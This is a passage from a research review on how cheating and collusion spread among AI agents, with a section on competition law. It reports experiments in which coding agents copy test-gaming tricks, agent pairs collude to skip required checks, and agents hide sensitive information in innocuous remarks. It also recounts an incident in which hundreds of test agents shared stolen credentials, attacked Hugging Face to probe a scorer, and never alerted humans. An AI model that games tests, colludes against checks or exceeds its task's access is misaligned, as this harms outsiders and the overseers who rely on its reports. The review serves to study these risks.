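| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.0 | 16.4 | 1.4 | 59.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| Six other open models | 0.0–0.4 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.0–4.4 |

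The last column takes the problems where the target's first submission failed and gives the share on which it cheated at least once in later attempts. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the trick in its first submission, but it copied the trick later on a quarter of the problems where that submission failed. A safety test of first submissions alone would have missed this.

A low rate of cheating can also reflect a lack of skill. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the six other open models, never copied the Qwen source's trick from code in a first submission, and it cheated on only about 1 per cent of the problems it had to retry. But it evidently would use the trick once it was explained. When the source wrote a plan in plain language and Llama wrote the program, Llama cheated on 16 per cent of problems in a single attempt, and on 41 per cent when the source could revise the plan after each failure. With an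 honest planner, it never cheated.

### Down the chain

To remove the source, Hu and colleagues built chains of six agents that all ran on the same model. Only the first agent saw the source's solutions. Each later agent's examples were the previous agent's own passing solutions.

On the full set of problems, the agents produced many honest solutions, which diluted the cheats from one step to the next. Hu and colleagues then repeated the chains using only hard problems, which the model had solved in at most four of eight attempts without examples. Cheating persisted in several of these chains. It stayed common among Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agents with the Qwen source's trick, and became much more common along the chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents with the Gemma source's trick.

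A theorem in the paper gives the condition for growth. Let $x_t$ be the fraction of cheats among the passing solutions that agent $t$ hands on, and $k$ the number of those solutions that the next agent sees before each attempt. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that the next agent cheats if exactly one of the $k$ examples is a cheat, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes without cheating if none of them is. Then, while cheats are rare,

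$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{x_t} \approx \mathcal{R}, \quad \text{where } \mathcal{R} = k \cdot \frac{\theta_1}{u_0}$$

A small fraction of cheats shrinks if the growth factor $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The theorem assumes that agents draw their examples at random, that their probabilities of cheating and passing stay the same along the chain, and that no agent cheats without having seen a cheat.

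Two cases with invented numbers show why the supply of honest solutions matters. In both, an agent sees five examples per attempt, 2 per cent of the available examples are cheats, and an agent that sees one cheat copies it 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attempts, agents see a cheat about 100 times and produce about 10 new cheats.

If the problems are easy and agents pass honestly 90 per cent of the time, the next agent receives about 900 honest solutions and 10 cheats, so the fraction of cheats falls from 2 to 1.1 per cent. The growth factor is 5 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.56, so another step reduces the fraction to about 0.6 per cent.

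Suppose the problems are hard and agents pass honestly only 20 per cent of the time. The next agent receives the same 10 cheats but only about 200 honest solutions, so the fraction of cheats rises to 4.8 per cent. The growth factor is 2.5, and another step brings the fraction to roughly 10 per cent. The fraction grows because failed honest attempts never reach the next agent while the cheats pass, even though the agents are no more inclined to cheat than before.

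### Better excuses

Hu and colleagues estimate a growth factor of 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the cheats come with comments that justify them. Without such comments, the factor on hard problems was below 1. On the full set of problems it was below 1 with or without comments, as it was for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets.

The comments changed along the chain. The Gemma source's trick began as a bare command that looked out of place in a solution. Later agents placed it within normal code and added explanations, which an AI judge found increasingly persuasive. When Hu and colleagues used the sixth agent in one of these chains as a new source, Qwen3-235B cheated in 87 per cent of submissions, compared with 16 per cent after examples from the original source. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the rate rose from 15 to 83 per cent, but for GPT-5.5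 it reached only 1.4 per cent.

Nobody instructed the agents to improve the excuse, and selection is a likely explanation for why it improved. Each agent sees only solutions that passed, and hands on only the versions of the cheat it was willing to write. Versions that later agents readily copy become more common, whatever makes them appealing.

The theorem does not cover this process because it assumes a fixed probability of copying. It also describes only the period when cheats are rare. Even with a growth factor below 1, cheating can persist or grow if it starts out common enough, for instance if agents copy much more readily after seeing three cheats than after seeing one. The evidence for a factor above 1 comes from one model and one kind of trick, and the confidence interval is wide.

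### Adding honest solutions

If cheating grows because honest solutions are scarce, a larger supply of them should stop it. Hu and colleagues tested this by mixing correct solutions into the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains on hard problems. If a share π of the candidate solutions comes from this extra supply, the growth factor becomes

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,k\,\theta_1}{(1-\pi)\,u_0 + \pi}$$

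They estimated that it would fall to 1 at a π of about 0.53. Cheating grew when there were no extra solutions, persisted at a share of 0.36 and declined at 0.53. At 0.69, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third step. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of easy and hard problems, because the problems stayed the same and only the supply of solutions changed.

The same pattern appeared in a different kind of team, where one agent combined four candidate solutions into a final one. When the cheating source's candidate was the only one that passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a cheating solution in 23 or 43 per cent of cases, depending on the source. When at least one honest candidate also passed, no model delivered a cheating solution more than 1 per cent of the time.

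A manager can unintentionally increase cheating on its team. In another test, an agent assigned each problem to one of four coders after looking at their past submissions and test results. Several models in this role chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same coder. They did not cheat themselves, but their choices would expose a team that shares its work to more cheats.

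### The price of code review

A reviewer can lower the growth factor without supplying any solutions. If it accepts a fraction $a_H$ of the cheats and a fraction $a_N$ of the other passing solutions, the factor becomes $\mathcal{R}\,a_H/a_N$. To bring a factor of 3.40 below 1, a reviewer that accepts 90 per cent of the other solutions must accept fewer than about 26 per cent of the cheats. If it lowers both acceptance rates by the same proportion, the fraction of cheats grows as fast as before.

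Hu and colleagues first prompted the coders to check, before each submission, whether their code really solved the problem or only exploited the test. This reduced cheating in every model they tried, though most models still produced some cheats. A separate reviewing agent blocked most cheats, and several reviewers let through almost none. But even these reviewers rejected some genuine solutions, which does the most harm on hard problems, where genuine solutions are scarce. Most reviewers also accepted more cheats when they learned that the code had passed the automatic test.

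### Two agents that waive a rule together

A coder that copies a trick gains from it, and its teammates may not notice. In other settings, breaking the rules benefits an agent only if another agent goes along with it. *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses a game in which two agents check each other's work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a shorter version to find out what keeps the collusion going.

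In each episode of an experiment by Cahyono, Shi, Zhang and Yang, two agents each test a small program for bugs and record a conclusion. They then exchange evidence and accept or reject each other's work. The rule lets an agent accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200 characters, so they can follow the rule only by rejecting. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches whether the partner's work was in fact correct, and accepting usually earns more. Across ten models, pairs ended up accepting each other's work in 94 per cent of runs. Some did so after an explicit agreement, others after one agent had privately relaxed the rule.

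This is joint cheating, and it harms anyone who relies on the agents to check the logs. Both papers call it collusion, but it isn't tacit collusion in the economist's sense because no price or customer is involved.

Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, saved the history at that point, and continued from it several times, changing one thing each time. This allows the same kind of comparison as a forced-deviation test, because all versions share the same past. Cahyono did this with 15 pairs for each of three models.

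| Episodes in which both agents accepted (%) | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
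| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion, but not to keep it going. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted. Pairs that had made an explicit agreement were no quicker to stop colluding than pairs that had drifted into accepting.

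### A new partner

When Cahyono replaced one agent in a colluding pair and stopped the reward, the new pair never colluded. The remaining agent kept the habit it had formed with its old partner and accepted unverified work in most of its verdicts: 73 per cent for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. The new agent never accepted unverified work, so without the reward the habit did not spread.

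Cahyono cites Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), who found in *Robust algorithmic collusion* that collusion between Q-learning pricing programs is fragile when they meet new rivals, because each program's strategy fits the rival it trained with. The language-model agents, by contrast, had concluded that a summary was good enough, and this conclusion applies to any partner.

Collusion returned when the reward was still on. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent colluded in at least two of the next five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs for pairs of new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded this often in every run, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

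A pair colludes only if both agents accept, so much of this apparent spread may come from pairing a newcomer with an agent that already accepts. In the GPT-6-Luna pairs, the experienced agent accepted 75 per cent of the time and the newcomer 40 per cent. If they decided independently, both would accept in 30 per cent of episodes, which is close to the actual 33 per cent. New GPT-6-Luna agents paired with each other accepted 31 per cent of the time, which is not clearly lower than the 40 per cent for newcomers with experienced partners. Only the Gemini results provide good evidence that an experienced partner of the same model made a newcomer more willing to break the rule. Gemini newcomers accepted 49 per cent of the time with an experienced partner and 22 per cent in new pairs.

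### What a memory wipe removes

Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair when the reward had stopped. While the reward continued, two agents without memories learned to collude again, at very different speeds. Resetting the agents without removing the incentive may therefore delay collusion by only a few episodes.

Partial deletion was less reliable. Each time, Cahyono stopped the reward and removed the agents' past messages, their private reflections or the reasons recorded for their verdicts.

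| Episodes in which both agents accepted (%) | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages removed | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reflections removed | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Verdict reasons removed | 26 | 99 | 100 |

Removing the messages was enough to stop the habit in GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek, so the part of the record that sustains the habit varies by model. As in Vaid's experiments, the habit depended on the text of the conversation.

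The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the limit on message length and planted faulty work for one of the agents to check. Across the three models, agents with a history of collusion accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results, so they were evidently still checking whether the work was right. Cahyono acknowledges that accepting a summary is a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule, and considers only its persistence a problem. Agents that break a sensible rule for gain may be easier or harder to reform than these.

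The sample also favours persistence because it includes only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped more readily. Cahyono tried to extend the test to two simulated markets, but new agents there had no competitive behaviour to return to, so persistent collusion would have looked the same as inertia. Whether a cartel of language-model sellers would survive a change of members is therefore still unknown.

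### Majorities that outlast their cause

Hu and colleagues studied a method that agents could copy. A habit such as accepting summaries requires no new skill and is closer to a norm, a way of behaving that each agent follows partly because others do. The population experiments concern very simple norms. Their agents choose between two opinions or two words, which doesn't involve learning a trick or breaking a rule.

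In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 50 agents that run on the same model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reads a list of all the others' opinions and names the one it supports. It has no memory, receives no reward and hears no arguments. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political.

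The agents' choices fit a formula from the physics of magnets. If $N_a$ of the $N$ agents hold the first opinion and $N_b$ the second, let $m = (N_a - N_b)/N$. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning, which is positive if it favours the first opinion. Take β = 2 and h = 0.2 as an illustration. In an evenly divided group, the agent chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. If nine tenths of the group hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only 8 per cent of the time, so the group stays with an opinion that its members would not have favoured in an even split. This can happen if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, specifically if

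$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

which is about 0.27 for β = 2. Over 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent did for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call such a state collective misalignment. The name is rather strong for a group of agents that prefer one of two political labels.

The experimenters tested whether a minority could bring about such a state by adding stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, and later removing them. In one case, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept the new opinion after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the group's own leaning was too strong. In some other cases, a stubborn minority of less than 10 per cent was enough.

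The equations also suggest that it takes fewer stubborn agents to return such a group to its original leaning than to turn it against that leaning. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, about 20 stubborn agents are needed to turn 50 others against their leaning, but only two or three to turn them back. If sellers followed the majority in this way when money was at stake, a few stubborn discounters could similarly overturn a norm against undercutting, to the benefit of customers.

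The group keeps its opinion although no agent remembers anything, because each agent sees the others' current opinions. Wiping memories, which ended the collusion among Cahyono's pairs, would have no effect here. To change the group's opinion, someone would have to reset enough of the displayed opinions at the same time, as in Ellison's amnesty.

Changing a norm also usually takes more initial support than spreading a copied method. A cheat can spread from a handful of examples if its growth factor is above 1. In a conforming group that already agrees, a few dissenters usually give way to the majority, so the norm changes only if there are enough dissenters to reach the tipping point.

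### How many agents it takes

A small test group may be a poor guide to a large population. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that each model had a critical group size above which agents no longer reached agreement. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to how agents read lists of votes. An agent recognises a strong majority in a list of any length, but has more trouble recognising a narrow one as the list grows. If this is right, a model that reads long lists more accurately will conform in larger groups, and giving agents a summary of the vote might have the same effect.

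In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a naming game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. That leaves only 1,365 possible memories, so Flint and colleagues could record a model's probability of choosing each word given each memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations of up to about 10,000 agents without calling the model again.

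Groups of 24 agents sometimes had a stronger preference than single agents, sometimes developed a preference where single agents had none, and sometimes settled on the word that single agents liked less. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred the first, but groups of six or more favoured the second. Testing Llama agents alone or in groups of four would have led to the wrong prediction for these larger groups.

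Larger groups were also more predictable. A few lucky early matches can decide which word wins in a small group, but they average out in a large one, and the word that agents adopt more readily as they gain experience wins every time. The group size needed for this ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

A committed minority can overturn a word that a large group has already settled on. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), the minority needed to do this approaches a fixed share as the population grows from a hundred to ten thousand agents. Overturning the word in a larger population therefore takes more agents, but not a larger proportion. This matters on platforms where one person can open thousands of accounts and so could supply the extra agents.

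City St George's, the London university where the study originated, points out that Flint and colleagues measured only the gap between what single agents prefer and what the group adopts. This gap doesn't show whether either word is harmful. All the agents in a population also ran on the same model. In mixed populations, agents would differ in their preferences and in how readily they follow others, so a tipping point measured on one model might not hold.

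## Observation of pricing software and agents in use

Researchers who study real markets can seldom run a forced-deviation test. They usually have only a record of prices, and they often don't know which sellers use software. Their evidence about causes is weaker than evidence from an experiment, but it concerns prices that customers actually paid.

### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report each price change to the competition authority as it happens. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

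The record doesn't show who bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from abrupt shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

A station may adopt software because its business is already changing, so a later rise in margins is weak evidence that the software caused it. Assad and her co-authors therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand to estimate the software's effect. When a head office promotes the software, its stations become more likely to adopt it for reasons largely unrelated to local conditions.

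In the 2020 working-paper version, adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, and rose by 28 per cent if both did. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted.

Software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors, so the software seems to have affected competition itself. The delay fits the idea that the programs, or the people who set them up, gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable. But simulated programs can also reach high prices slowly because they learn badly, and it is hard to tell which happened without a forced-deviation test. A brand might also introduce the software together with a new pricing policy, and the software's estimated effect would then include the policy's.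 Or competitors might buy from one supplier that coordinates their prices, as plaintiffs have alleged of RealPage's rent-setting software in the United States. The evidence that adoption raised margins is fairly strong, but tacit collusion is only one plausible explanation.

### Fast and slow online retailers

Pricing software can also raise prices without any threat of punishment. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online US retailers for *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023). Some retailers could change prices every hour, while others did so only once a day or once a week. The faster retailers tended to charge less for the same products.

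A difference in speed can raise both sellers' prices. Suppose two sellers' goods cost nothing to make, and each seller sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they set their prices at the same moment, both charge 4 and earn 32. Now suppose one seller can change its price only once a week, while the other can respond within the hour. If the slow seller raises its price, the fast one will find it profitable to raise its own by a quarter as much, so the slow seller loses fewer customers. The slow seller then charges 4.29 and earns 32.1, while the fast one charges 4.07 and earns 33.2. They would earn 36 each if they maximized their joint profit, so the profit index is 0.16, although neither seller has threatened the other.

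If the slow seller cut its price by 0.40, the fast seller would also cut its price, by 0.10, because the lower price would now be its most profitable one. A forced-deviation test would detect this response, so the experimenter would have to check whether a rival cuts its price by more than is immediately profitable.

Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' data and estimated that this kind of competition raised prices by about 5 per cent, compared with a simulated market in which all retailers set prices simultaneously. Because the comparison market is simulated, the estimate depends heavily on the model. The German results don't look like an effect of unequal speed. When only one of two stations adopts the software, their speeds differ, but margins rose only when both had adopted it.

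### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which language-model agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with a budget of $100, then posted listings and haggled in a shared chat channel without checking back with the employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

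Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time but did not carry out their deals. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Because the assignment was random, researchers can measure the value of a better agent without the indirect methods that the petrol-station study needed.

In the two mixed markets, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four markets, Opus sellers got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $35 with a Haiku seller. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the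 chance of a sale.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

The experiment doesn't test for collusion. Most of the goods were second-hand belongings, so few sellers were competing to supply the same thing, and the market closed after a week. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The higher price for the ruby came from a better opening offer and several interested buyers, and nothing suggests that sellers avoided undercutting one another. The survey is still relevant, because customers who can't tell that they got a worse deal than someone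 else are unlikely to notice that every seller is charging too much.

There is no well-known case of tacit collusion between language-model sellers in actual use. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions cartels, but they formed in Vending-Bench Arena, not in a real market. The review covers safety incidents and does not survey markets. Outsiders also seldom know which sellers use a language model, so such collusion could exist undocumented.

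### The Hugging Face incident

The evidence that agents join one another in breaking rules is much better. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. They gained access to its private data and code.

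Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as theirs.

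Most of the agents on the board were stuck on their tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed were among these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible, although OpenAI had not intended this.

The agents soon found a way to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. They thought an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they kept looking for a cheat that would look legitimate. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the scorer worked.

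### What the agents shared

In the week to 13 July, the agents posted about 37,000 messages with information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, and more than 5,000 files. They shared stolen credentials, working methods and warnings about experiments that had gone wrong. They also assigned each other work. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to it.

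Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, although a discovery posted on the board was a public good. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. One agent promised to do this and then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, and the first agent's reasoning suggests that it decided to go ahead.

Two differences from the laboratory games may explain this generosity. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Many agents also believed they had already spoiled their scores by looking at a forbidden answer, so they had little left to lose. Their cooperation harmed outsiders, as a cartel's does.

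Agents on the board also developed some of the institutions that theories of cooperation among strangers rely on. They used names that mostly stayed with the same agent, and they could place a hold on an action or veto it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. These rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead when nobody replied.

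### Who joined and who objected

Agents had been on the board for more than two days before the attack began in earnest on 11 July. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed that a new method gave access to Hugging Face's data, and that share rose above 90 per cent within hours. The 90 per cent is a share of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, so it excludes many of the 1,200 that used the board.

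To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared access or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
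| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

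In one case, an objection changed another agent's behavior. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of a person to gain access, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent had probably taken part in the attack itself. As in the experiments with a cheating teammate, an explicit objection from a peer could work, but this one stopped only the email, and the attack continued.

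No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. Some reported problems to the board instead, which didn't help when most board members were involved.

### What the logs can show about influence

OpenAI concludes that messages between agents, together with the impossible tasks and the models' persistence, caused the agents to deviate from their goal. The logs strongly support part of this claim, since Wijk and colleagues could often trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it and acted on it. OpenAI also describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that used a credential from the board to read protected data, so access passed from one model to another.

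Researchers can use the logs to distinguish copying from independent invention, as they did with the board's mailboxes. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first mailbox. As mailboxes spread across the board, one agent inspected another's, reasoned that the new convention would be useful and made its own. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found. Someone who saw only the growing number of mailboxes could easily have assumed that they were all derived from the first.

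It is harder to tell whether the board made agents more willing to attack. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may have given such agents an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. Nearly all of the 100 joiners had the same goal and faced the same obstacle, and most agents were copies of one model. They could therefore have responded alike to news of a working method without following one another's example.

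In May, during an unrelated training run, an agent that couldn't find a file used somebody else's exposed credential to search for it on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's account of earlier incidents. An agent could therefore misuse access to Hugging Face without the July board. But this one case doesn't show how many agents would have joined a large attack without seeing others do so.

The transcripts cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group to show how often agents with equally hopeless tasks tried to attack outside systems when they had no contact with others. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to participate in the board. Those agents may have been more persistent, or they may have had more time to find it.

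The data have further weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the investigators found that it made mistakes and was often biased in favor of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model, which had taken part in the incident. They also had to reconstruct the time of each action, usually to within a minute but sometimes with errors of hours. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the falsifications the investigators noticed were small tests. These problems make the counts of motives less reliable, but they cast little doubt on the fact that hundreds of agents joined.

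On 6 July, two days before the main board appeared, OpenAI had replaced the service that hosted an earlier board. This erased the board's messages, but new agents soon began communicating in a similar way. Unlike the habits in the experiments by Vaid and Cahyono, this one did not depend on earlier text. The internal research model had been trained while agents were already using improvised boards, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded such communication, so the model's agents could start again with an empty board.

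On 19 July, after most of the original agents had stopped running, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. This is a clear case of agents copying a method from others they had had no contact with.

Researchers could measure how much peers' example influences agents by restarting the agents from a saved point and removing the news that others had joined, while leaving the credentials and methods in place. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

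## What competition law reaches and what market designers can change

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which left investigators a long trail of messages, pricing programs that only watch one another's prices leave none. This makes such cases hard to prosecute, because the main laws against cartels prohibit agreements, not high prices.

### Agreements and parallel prices

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Competitors who charge the same high price have not necessarily made such an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit cannot go ahead if it alleges only parallel behaviour and a bare claim that the firms conspired. Plaintiffs must therefore allege facts that point to an agreement before they can demand the internal documents that might prove it.

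Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. A firm may still adapt to what it sees its rivals do. In the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the European Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Tacit collusion is often such an explanation. Two petrol station owners can legally keep their prices high by matching each other's signs. If one phones the other to suggest the same price, they break the law, even though their customers pay no more than before.

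UK law uses the same two categories. But in *AI and collusion* (4 March 2026), the Competition and Markets Authority, the main UK competition regulator, says it may also be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation. It would not have to establish whether the firms had a common understanding, or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit.

### Shared software, messages and public prices

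Of the new cases, existing law most easily covers those in which rivals buy the same pricing service, at least if the service pools their confidential data. Each firm deals only with the supplier, but the supplier carries information between them. The CMA warns that a firm may break UK law if it can reasonably expect a recommended price to draw on a rival's confidential information, even if nobody has told it this. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that the regulator is already investigating one suspected case of such sharing, involving the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott and a data tool from CoStar.

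When agents exchange messages, those messages can be evidence of an agreement. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to do it. People made that agreement, but the AI sellers in Vending-Bench agreed on price floors without being asked to, so an owner might plead ignorance. That defence looks weak, because the CMA (2026) tells businesses in its consumer law guidance that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal, and there is no obvious reason for competition law to be more lenient. Hidden messages are a harder problem. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a remark about the weather.

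If the agents only watch prices, there may be no agreement. The CMA accepts that its ordinary prohibition applies only to conduct that amounts to an agreement or a concerted practice. It says that autonomous agents could tacitly coordinate in theory and have done so in simulations. It is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion, offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and has extended leniency to firms that confess to sharing sensitive data through an algorithm.

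### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out two claims under Section 1. The first is that landlords agreed to share confidential data, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, which the software used to price competing flats. The second is that landlords agreed with RealPage to use software designed to align their rents. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

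The two sides announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. Its main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the landlord's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- The current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state. Future models trained on confidential data may not distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.
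- Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent. Any limits on increases and decreases must be symmetrical, and each landlord must set its own.
- RealPage must stop collecting rivals' data through market surveys, accept a monitor for three years and help the government in its case against the landlords.

The rule on symmetrical limits matters because asymmetrical limits can raise the average rent without any agreement between landlords. Suppose the software's estimate of the best rent alternates each month between $1,000 and $1,050. If the software may raise the rent by up to 5 per cent at a time but cut it by only 2 per cent, the rent will alternate between $1,050 and $1,029 and average about $1,040 instead of $1,025.

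The RealPage settlement includes no financial penalties or findings of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The government has continued to settle with landlords. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 flats, accepted terms in July 2026 that restrict more than its use of data. It also may not agree with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product (Justice Department, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026). The Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with another manager, Pinnacle, on 4 September. Nine state attorneys general reached a $7 million settlement with the landlord LivCor (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026).

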